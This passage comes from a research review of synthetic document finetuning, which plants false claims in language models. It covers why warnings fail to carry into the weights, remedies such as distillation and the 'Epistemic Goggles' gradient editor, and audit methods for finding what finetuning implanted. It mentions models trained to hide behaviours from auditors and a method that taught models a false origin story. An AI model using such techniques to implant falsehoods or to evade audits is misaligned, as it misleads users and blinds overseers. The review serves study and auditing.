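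The effect of distillation might also fade. In the Vesuvius experiment, belief returned once the researchers stopped training on the original model's answers. A distilled model has learned to call the story false, which may last longer than learning only not to mention it. Penman kept the teacher's answers in the loss throughout, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts without them.

### Steering during training

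Another family of methods changes the model's activations during training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. In preventative steering, developers add this vector during finetuning and remove it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from people's judgements, explains that with the vector added, the model no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea but uses a prompt instead of a vector.

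A similar method might help with false stories. If finetuning partly teaches models to treat things in general as real, as the results of Nutter and colleagues suggest, adding a vector for that tendency during training could leave less of it in the weights. None of these sources tests this. Steering can also have effects that the usual checks miss. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that earlier work recommended the method because it preserved models' abilities, but didn't check whether they still refused harmful requests.

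### Editing the gradient

Developers can also leave the documents unchanged and alter the weight updates that training on them produces. One crude method is to discard some of the updates. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on short, strange texts, including one that associates joy with the colour vermilion. The model trained on that text also brought up vermilion when asked about the colour of polluted water. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand before training were especially likely to spread this way.

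The researchers reduced the spread by ignoring the largest parameter updates, or by rewriting the text so that the surprising word became easier to predict. These methods cut the spread by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the text. They are better suited to stopping a fact from leaking into unrelated answers than to preserving a framing, because a model that learned the Sheeran story this way would presumably still assert it when asked about the race.

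A more precise approach trains a second network to rewrite the gradient. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced one called MEND for correcting single facts. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error arriving at its output. If each vector has 10,000 numbers, the matrix has 100 million, but MEND needs to handle only 20,000. It turns $u$ and $\delta$ into new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$ and changes the weights by

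$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

with a step size $\alpha$ learned for each layer. For longer inputs, it adds up the changes from all the tokens.

To train the editor, the researchers gave it a question and the desired answer, such as the new prime minister's name. They then scored the edited model on a rewording of the question and on an unrelated input:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{locality}}$$

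The edit loss is low if the model gives the new answer to the reworded question, and the locality loss is low if its output on the unrelated input hasn't changed. In GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits to the model's text continuations, compared with 80% for ordinary finetuning, and did less damage to its predictions on other text.

MEND makes each edit in a single step. Its success rate in a small model fell from 98% for one edit to 67% when Mitchell and colleagues applied 125 at once. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND also deteriorates as the model's weights move away from their pretrained values, until it can no longer edit at all. This deterioration would be a serious problem in SDF, where the weights keep changing for hundreds of steps.

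### Epistemic Goggles

In July 2026, Penman described Epistemic Goggles, a gradient editor designed for that situation. Unlike MEND, it doesn't need to be given the desired answer. During ordinary finetuning on false documents, it changes each gradient so that the model learns the content as fictional, even though the documents carry no warning.

A small editor sits beside each LoRA addition and works only while the model computes its gradient. For every token, the editor takes in the vector entering the layer, the gradient arriving at the layer's output, and a compressed version of what the LoRA currently adds there. Together these indicate what the text contains, what the loss is pushing the layer to learn, and how much the LoRA has learned already. From them the editor computes a correction for each token and averages the corrections over the document. The result is the residual, $\hat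 r$, which is added to the ordinary gradient $g$:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Adam}(\phi,\ g + \hat r)$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the LoRA's two matrices, and Adam is the standard procedure for turning a gradient into a training step. After finetuning, the developer removes the editors, which leaves an ordinary LoRA.

The editors learn which residuals produce the right framing through two nested training loops. The inner loop finetunes a new LoRA on documents about some subject while the editors add their residuals. The outer loop then tests the resulting model on questions, compares its answers with a teacher's, and adjusts the editors to bring the next LoRA closer to the teacher.

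The teacher is the original Qwen3-8B with a long prompt. The prompt includes the framing, the relevant real fact, a paragraph about the story and a question, and tells the model to answer as if from memory. For an invented material called Crysolene-7, the teacher explains that it is fictional but still reports its supposed strength and inventor. The student sees only the question. Some questions concern the planted claim, while others, the locality questions, have nothing to do with it and should get the original model's usual answers. The outer loss adds the two together:

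$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{locality}}$$

Both terms use the reverse KL divergence, which compares the student's probabilities $p_s$ with the teacher's $p_t$ over the possible next tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_t) = \sum_v p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

The reverse divergence penalizes hedging more than the forward divergence, which swaps the roles of teacher and student. If the teacher gives "fictional" a probability of 98% and "real" 2%, while the student gives each 50%, the reverse divergence is 1.27 and the forward divergence is 0.60. In practice, the choice made little difference to the results, although training was less stable with the forward divergence.

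Tracking how every residual in a long run affects the final model would take too much memory. Penman instead runs the inner loop in groups of 20 steps, then replays two stretches of three steps each and tracks the residuals' effects only there. The inner runs start short and gradually lengthen to as many as 15 groups, or 300 steps. The longer runs train the editors to handle a LoRA that has already learned a good deal, where MEND tends to fail.

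The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects, with roughly 40,000 documents and ten questions per subject. It also included four of the six claims from Mayne and colleagues. Penman kept back the other two, about Sheeran and the dentist, for testing.

### Results on unseen stories

For the main test, Penman finetuned new LoRAs on each of the two remaining claims for 656 steps. The training data mixed about ten thousand documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, and the editors changed only the gradients from the false documents. The test measured resistance, the share of answers that coherently treat the story as false.

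There were also two sets of smaller tests, one on 24 invented novelists and one on 50 invented entities from different fields. Each subject had one paragraph and five paraphrases, and finetuning lasted only 20 steps.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Documents with warnings | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
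| In-context distillation | 0.95 | 1.00 | not run | not run |
| Goggles, fictional framing | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Goggles, source attribution | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The two rows for ordinary finetuning replicate negation neglect. Warnings made no difference to the Sheeran score. The dentist's score was lower with warnings than without, though the score without them varied a lot between runs.

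Goggles nearly matches distillation on Sheeran but does worse on the dentist, where about a quarter of the answers still fail. Its advantage is that it needed no new questions or teacher answers for any of these subjects. An appendix to the paper gives 0.90 on Sheeran for both distillation and the fictional framing, slightly below the figures in the main table.

The source-attribution version replaces "fictional" with a specific account of where the documents came from. Its teacher attributes them to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that supposedly inserted them to test whether models absorb false claims. Models trained this way named Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected claims about the dentist, but in only 10% of those about Sheeran, where the questions were more varied. They never named it in answers to neutral questions, but gave the attribution nearly every time they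 were asked whether the story was real. They apparently stored the attribution as a fact about the documents and mentioned it when relevant.

The models kept their general abilities. After training on the Sheeran documents through Goggles, Qwen3-8B scored 0.70 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same as the original model. It scored 0.46 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 0.43 for the original. In the small tests, the models also retained true facts related to each invented subject, with a drift of 0.007 compared with 0.003 after ordinary finetuning. The drift was larger, at 0.033, with the source attribution.

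These figures warrant some caution. The long tests used five questions per claim. GPT-5.5 judged those answers, but the original Qwen3-8B judged the small tests. The margins of error come from shuffling the documents with the same trained editors, so they don't include variation from retraining the editors.

### Parts, costs and limits

Leaving out parts of the design usually broke it. When Penman trained the editors only on runs of 20 steps, resistance on Sheeran fell to 0.32 (0.15 in the appendix) and the TruthfulQA score fell to 0.12. Training failed altogether when the editors had no access to what the LoRA had already learned, when they received an average over the document instead of separate tokens, or when they used only linear functions.

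Editors whose output was restricted to one direction still scored 0.98 on Sheeran, but only 0.26 on the novelists. So a single direction per layer can be enough to frame one story over a long run, but it doesn't work reliably across many subjects.

Training one set of editors took about 12 hours on 16 H100 chips (roughly 190 GPU-hours). A developer with a single false story would probably be better off with distillation, while one with hundreds could spread that compute across them. But the editors work only for the framing, model and LoRA configuration they were trained with. To mark some documents as fiction and others as 3% likely, a developer would need two sets, and would have to retrain both for the next model.

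All the experiments used LoRA on one model with 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the method works on larger models or when training changes all the weights. The longest inner runs in the editors' training had 300 steps, and the framing held for more than twice that in testing. Much longer inner runs made the editors' training unstable, so making the framing last longer may be difficult.

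The learning rate is another problem. Penman reports that the framing doesn't take hold when finetuning uses a lower rate than the editors trained with. But the two long tests worked at a tenth of that rate, perhaps because their many extra steps compensated. If Goggles does need a high learning rate, it would be difficult to combine with the low rate that kept false facts tied to their tag in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments.

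A developer also has to decide which documents go through the editors. This takes less knowledge than local negation, because the developer only needs to know that a document is false, not which sentences are false or what the truth is. But it doesn't help with falsehoods that nobody has spotted.

### Restoring the framing or overriding the claim

The success of Goggles shows that a LoRA has room for a story together with its framing, and that the right kind of gradient steps can store both. It doesn't establish that negation neglect happens because the framing never reaches the weights, and it doesn't explain why ordinary gradient steps fail to store both when the documents contain a warning.

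Goggles applies the same framing to every document that goes through it, whether or not the framing is correct. Its documents contain no warnings, so it doesn't make warnings work better. In these tests, the models learned to say, falsely, that Redwood Research had planted the documents, which Penman and Mayne's team produced. Because Goggles can teach a false origin this effectively, it is imposing a conclusion on the model.

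The resulting weights give mixed evidence about how Goggles works. Averaged over the LoRA's matrices, the most an update could stretch an input was a factor of 43, compared with 3.5 after ordinary finetuning. But the framing doesn't depend on an unusually large update, since capping the factor at 3.35 left resistance at 0.98 on Sheeran and 0.78 on the dentist. About 99% of each update's strength was in a single direction, which resembles the steering vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues found. Goggles may therefore work by attaching a strong signal for "fictional" to the story's subject, which would outweigh the claim when the model answers but not remove it.

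Distillation and Goggles both rely on a loss computed from answers to questions that contain no warning. This fits the view that ordinary finetuning fails because it never penalises the model for asserting the claim when asked. But training directly on the desired answers would probably overcome most other causes of the failure too, so this is weak evidence for that view.

Penman also says the framing persists under continued training, where earlier remedies reverted. But the editors were active for all 656 steps, whereas Mayne and colleagues removed their constraint before the second phase of the Vesuvius experiment. A comparable test would remove the editors partway through and continue training with ordinary gradients on the same documents. Without that test, the result doesn't show that a model's rejection of a claim is stable once the editors are gone.

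A modified version of Goggles could test the cause more directly. Researchers could train the editors on similar stories with and without warnings, and require them to apply the fictional framing only to the stories with warnings. The editors could add corrections only at the story's own tokens. Since each editor handles every token separately, it could tell the two kinds of story apart only if the warning had left a trace in the activations or gradients at those tokens. If the editors succeeded, it would show that the information is available where the model learns the claim and that ordinary training fails to use it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the trace might be missing or the editors might not have learned to find it.

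## Checking what finetuning has implanted

A developer who has tried one of these remedies needs to know whether it worked. Distillation and Goggles both train on answers to questions about the claim, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence about anything else the model may have kept. Other people have to examine finetuned models without having seen the training documents.

An audit has to establish what content the training put into the model, whether the model treats that content as true, and whether the documents had framed it differently. Researchers have fairly good tools for finding content and rougher ones for measuring belief. None of these tools tests for lost framing, though some could help.

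### Traces on unrelated text

Finetuning on a narrow subject changes how a model processes text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to work out what a model has learned. Their method, the activation difference lens, runs the original and finetuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activation from the finetuned model's, then averages over the $N$ texts:

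$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one text and leaves whatever finetuning adds everywhere. The researchers turn the resulting vector into a list of related tokens. They also scale the vector up and add it to the model's activations while the model writes. One small Gemma model had learned false advice about baking cakes, and its token list included "Culinary". With the vector added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a cake-baking method.

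To measure how useful this is, the team gave the results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each of 33 finetuned models had learned. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. For planted facts, a 2 means the agent found the right topic, and higher grades require specific details.

| Agent | Models with an average grade of at least 2 | Models with an average grade of at least 4 |
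|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so both kinds of agent would probably do better today. The lens identifies only the content of the finetuning, so an agent that discovers a model was trained on hot ovens still doesn't know whether the model would recommend baking a cake at 450°F.

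### What ordinary text hides

These traces seem to be a form of overfitting, like the constant bias Slocum and colleagues found towards a planted fact. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models by replacing each activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

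This bias makes the model worse at predicting web pages, so mixing them into the training data penalises it. Adding 4,000 pages to 40,000 documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of pages and documents, no agent averaged above 2. The mixing also weakened belief in the planted facts in one small Llama model, but the other two models lost much less belief. A model can therefore still believe a claim after the trace that would reveal it has weakened. The standard SDF recipe uses equal amounts, which makes its models hard to audit with this method.

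Comparing outputs works better on such models. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the original and finetuned models on ordinary text, list the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears on these lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixing ratio they tried, up to two web pages per training document. A token's logit can rise a lot while the token remains too unlikely for the model to write, so the comparison finds changes that don't show up in conversation.

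Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tended to rise together in a model trained on false claims about baking and code comments. One group was about baking, another was about programming, and a third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. Finetuning therefore leaves traces of a document's form, which includes any warning, as well as its subject.

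Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, provide a stronger reason to think that an auditor could recover a warning. They let the finetuned model write freely, without the chat format, starting from nothing or from a single word such as "The". At each step they exaggerate what finetuning changed:

$$\log p(x) \propto (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \beta\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

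Suppose $\beta = 1$ and finetuning has raised the probability of "450" from 1% to 10%, while "the" stays at 20%. The formula gives "450" a weight of $0.10^2/0.01 = 1$ and "the" a weight of $0.20^2/0.20 = 0.2$. This makes "450" five times as likely as "the", up from half as likely in the finetuned model.

The researchers applied this to five sets of planted facts in four models, using the same finetuned models as Minder and colleagues. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the average grade was at least 4, and a grade of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted story.

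A Dr Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing in the output, though she was not part of any planted fact. Claude had invented her while writing the training documents and used her as an expert on every topic. She chaired an FDA committee in one set of documents and studied the chemistry of Roman concrete in another. On four of the five topics, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents.

The same method might recover a warning placed at the top of every document, since the warning would be even more common than Dr Rodriguez. The warnings in negation neglect experiments may also be easy to recover because a model that trains on them presumably learns to write them. This is untested, because these documents had no warnings. The frequency of a recovered phrase would also be a poor guide to its frequency in the training data. Dr Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5% of the documents about cakes but in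 49% of the text that the method recovered from models trained on them.

### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected activations from the model under study and added them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt, alongside an ordinary question. They trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications, and tasks that involved guessing the text before or after a given set of activations.

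The oracles can pick up some of what finetuning adds, even though none of their training examples came from a finetuned model. Karvonen and colleagues gave the auditing agent an oracle's descriptions in place of the activation difference lens. On models trained to give harmful advice, both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject, such as risky investments.

Recovering individual facts was harder. The researchers finetuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, ran them on a sentence containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The finetuned open models had not learned these facts very securely, since they answered open questions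 correctly more than 80% of the time but fell almost to chance on yes-or-no versions.

Oracles also tend to guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes improved training that raised the score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but reports that the oracles still frequently make things up. Repeated sampling helps. On a task of finding a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

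Oracles based on Qwen also tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On one task, this reduced accuracy to 50%, although the scores behind the answers separated the two classes well (AUC 0.83). An auditor who asks whether a model regards Sheeran's victory as true should therefore compare the "Yes" and "No" scores for that claim with the scores for other claims.

Looking inside a model may not be the best way to find out what it learned. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an auditing agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours and finds that it does best with tools that only send prompts, especially those that use other models to write a wide variety of prompts. This seems to contradict the large advantage of the activation difference lens, but the chat-only agents in that comparison had to think of their own questions, and many of the models in AuditBench were trained not to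 confess. The benchmark also finds that models trained on synthetic documents are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, so success with planted facts may not carry over to other kinds of finetuning.

### Probing for belief

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes to test whether models represent implanted claims the way they represent true ones. Their standard probe is a logistic regression on the finetuned Llama 70B's layer 35 activations at the last token of a statement. They trained it on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions and checked that it worked on other sets of simple statements.

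The researchers then gave the probe pairs of statements about each implanted claim, for example that cakes bake at 350°F and that they bake at 450°F. The test counts how often the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true one as false. After SDF, the probe did this at a high rate for most claims apart from the egregious ones.

A standard probe also classified the claim as true at a high rate in models that had only read it in a system prompt, and those models often gave the claim up when someone argued with them. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold it as a lasting belief.

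The adversarial version tests whether any direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They planted the true facts, also through synthetic documents, to keep the probe from simply detecting that kind of training.

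These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five claims about plausible earlier events.

Slocum and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to see what one adversarial probe relied on. Besides features for truth and falsehood, the probe used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which counted against a statement, and features for normal or expected text, which counted in its favour. The probe may have exploited the fact that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. They warn that being able to distinguish a claim from real knowledge "does not necessarily imply disbelief".

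The feature linked to hypotheticals can't be a remnant of a fictional label, because these documents had none. The link is still relevant to framing, since a model that kept such a label might represent the story in a similar way.

Probes can also respond to properties that only correlate with truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that existing probes often fail when a model plays a character who denies established facts, and that they often track whether the model is following instructions or how likely its response is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

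A probe that partly measures how likely a sentence is poses a serious problem for anyone studying negation neglect. Finetuning on thousands of stories about Sheeran's gold medal makes sentences about it more likely, with or without warnings around the stories, so the probe would score the claim as more true in both cases. Familiar misconceptions would make a useful control. If a probe classifies "people use only 10% of their brains" as true in a model that reliably denies it, the probe is probably responding to familiarity.

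Even a perfect probe wouldn't show what the model will say. Laubrock found the clearest gap between probe results and models' answers in a different task, judging whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order.

### Looking for words like "false"

The Jacobian lens is another way to look for disbelief. It estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the model's final output and gives the result as a list of tokens. Sutradhar and Roger count how many of the top ten tokens are words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", using 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones because Qwen uses both languages internally. If the model rejects a claim, more of these words should appear in the list, even if the model doesn't write any of them.

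In one test, they placed a fact in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and took the reading just after it, before any question. These are the average numbers of falsity words in layers 16 to 28:

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | The same fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | A false fact implanted in another model | 0.324 |

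By this measure, a finetuned model processes its implanted fact much as the original model processes a true one, but it still reacts to other falsehoods. This is better evidence than the first and third rows alone, because it shows that finetuning didn't remove the model's reaction to falsehoods in general.

The reaction to other falsehoods was still about 40% weaker than in the original model. Sutradhar and Roger saw a larger drop in the models they trained to accept any fact in a tag. For ordinary, untagged false statements in the system prompt, the reading fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Fitting a new lens to each model didn't change the results, so a faulty lens is unlikely to be the cause. A low reading for one claim could therefore mean the model has become less sceptical in general, so an auditor also needs readings for unrelated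 falsehoods.

The lens also seems better at comparing models than at comparing claims within a model. Readings were high for the original model, which maintained a false fact after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations, and low for the model trained on tagged facts, which did so in 47%. But within the latter model, the reading for a particular fact barely predicted whether the model would maintain it, with a correlation of 0.03.

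### Real or fictional

A simpler test for general damage asks a model to complete a sentence such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". Nutter and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$p(\text{entity is real}) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

They average this over several wordings and prompts, then subtract the average for fictional things from the average for real ones. A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that doesn't separate them at all scores 0. The subtraction cancels any general preference for the word "real".

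SDF reduces the separation, most of all for invented names that the model has never seen. Sutradhar and Roger used names such as the Ondari River and paired each with something real of the same kind. In models trained on a single false fact, the average separation for invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620. All of the drop came from the invented things, whose average probability of being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the average for the matching real things rose slightly. For famous fiction, the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

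The amount of damage depends heavily on the training. In Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues found that the separation for invented names fell from 0.87 to 0.31 after training on documents about AI systems with strange habits, but only to 0.67 after training on five of the false claims from Mayne and colleagues. When they added synthetic documents before instruction training instead, the probability that invented things were real was only 5 percentage points higher than in a model with no such documents. The damage may therefore come largely from finetuning a finished chat model rather than from the documents themselves.

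An audit of the claim about Brennan Holloway would need to include, as a control, invented dentists whose names appeared nowhere in the model's training. Suppose the finetuned model assigns a 90% probability to Holloway being real and 35% to the control dentists being real. Some of its confidence in him may then come from a general tendency to accept invented people as real.

### A proposal for detecting lost framing

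No tool described so far can show by itself that a model has lost a warning. A model that asserts Sheeran's victory may have trained on documents that endorsed the claim or on documents that warned against believing it. An auditor needs comparisons to tell which. The procedure described here is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

It uses three versions of one model: the original, a copy finetuned on the Sheeran documents without warnings, and a copy finetuned on the same documents with warnings. Dumas has already posted adapters online for both finetuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

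The auditor begins with direct questions, such as who won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The auditor then asks indirect questions, which should require the claim without stating it. These could include a request to estimate Sheeran's income from sports sponsorship or to write a quiz about British sprinters. Indirect questions guard against a model that has learned only to deny the claim when asked directly. Some of the facts that Tian and Rizoiu planted had a similar hidden effect.

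The auditor then restores the warning in two prompts. The first contains the warning without the story, followed by a question about the race. The second contains a complete training document with its warning. The original model should get the same prompts, because its answers show how much effect the warning can have when it is in the prompt. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the original model's belief rate was 15.3% with the negated documents in its prompt, so auditors shouldn't expect a finetuned model to reach zero. Rewording the warning would test whether the finetuned model is using its meaning or reacting to a familiar string.

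The combined answers of the copy trained with warnings would suggest different things:

| Direct question | Indirect question | Warning restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the victory | Relies on it | Denies it | The model stored the claim without the warning but can still use a warning it reads |
| Asserts the victory | Relies on it | Asserts it | The stored claim outweighs a warning that the original model would have followed |
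| Denies the victory | Ignores it | Asserts it | The warning has become a trigger for the claim |
| Denies the victory | Relies on it | Denies it | The model has learned to deny the claim but still uses it elsewhere |
| Denies the victory | Ignores it | Denies it | The model kept the framing, or never learned the story |

The first two rows would indicate negation neglect if the copy trained without warnings also asserts the victory. The third row is the gating problem, which ordinary questions would not reveal. To interpret the last row, the auditor can ask the model to tell the false story about Sheeran and the Olympics. If the model describes the training facility and calls the story fabricated, it has retained both the story and the warning. If it can't give any details of the story, it probably learned very little from the documents.

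Asking the model where the story came from would also help. A model might repeat the claim when asked about the race but mention the warning when asked about the documents, as some models seem to do with retracted papers. The auditor could also use the method of Brzozowski and colleagues, letting the model write freely after the words "Ed Sheeran" to see whether a warning appears. If it does, finetuning stored the warning in the weights, but the model fails to connect it to the answer.

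Small differences require a lot of answers. In the original experiment, the belief rates with and without warnings were 88.6% and 92.4%. With one answer to each of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.886\times0.114 + 0.924\times0.076}{50}} \approx 0.059$$

or about 6 percentage points, which is more than the difference itself. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,700 independent answers per model. Repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher.

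After asking the questions, the auditor can examine the activations. Subtracting the activations of the copy trained without warnings from those of the copy trained with warnings should cancel most of the story and leave what the warnings added, whereas the usual comparison with the original model would mostly recover the story. The auditor could apply the activation difference lens to the difference between the two copies, or use the Jacobian lens to count words about falsity.

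The position of the difference helps show what the model has learned. If words such as "fabricated" appear only at the start of unrelated texts, the model has probably learned to open documents with warnings. If they appear at Sheeran's name in an ordinary question, the model has stored some of the framing with Sheeran, but something else outweighs it in the answer. If they appear nowhere, the framing may be absent from the weights, or the tools may have missed it. Retraining both copies with different random seeds would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

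### What an audit can't settle

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers built to contain a known claim. This lets them score an audit but also makes the audit easier. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat finetuning leaves few or no readable traces, and they advise against treating narrowly finetuned models as realistic stand-ins for broadly finetuned ones. A production model may learn thousands of claims in one run, with a different kind of framing for each.

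In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model's behaviour may not be enough to establish what it believes. A prompt can change what a model seems to believe, or merely lead it to role-play. They add that finetuning a model to have a particular belief doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to show that the training produced the belief and not a conditioned response. They suggest changing the model's circumstances and checking whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model held the belief. The indirect questions and restored warnings do this on a small scale.

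Developers can also spoil these tests by training on them. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt, and they used the same behavior to measure belief. They say this makes the measurement harder to trust, since the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more firmly. A remedy for negation neglect would have the same problem if it trained a model on the auditor's questions.

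An outside auditor may have only the finished model, without the original weights that the activation difference lens requires. If the company offers the model only as a chat service, the auditor may also lack the probabilities that the other comparisons use. The auditor can still ask about Sheeran and catch the model's error about the race by checking the Olympic results. But models trained with and without warnings give almost the same answers. If no prompt brings out a trace of the warning, the auditor needs the training documents to find out whether there was one.
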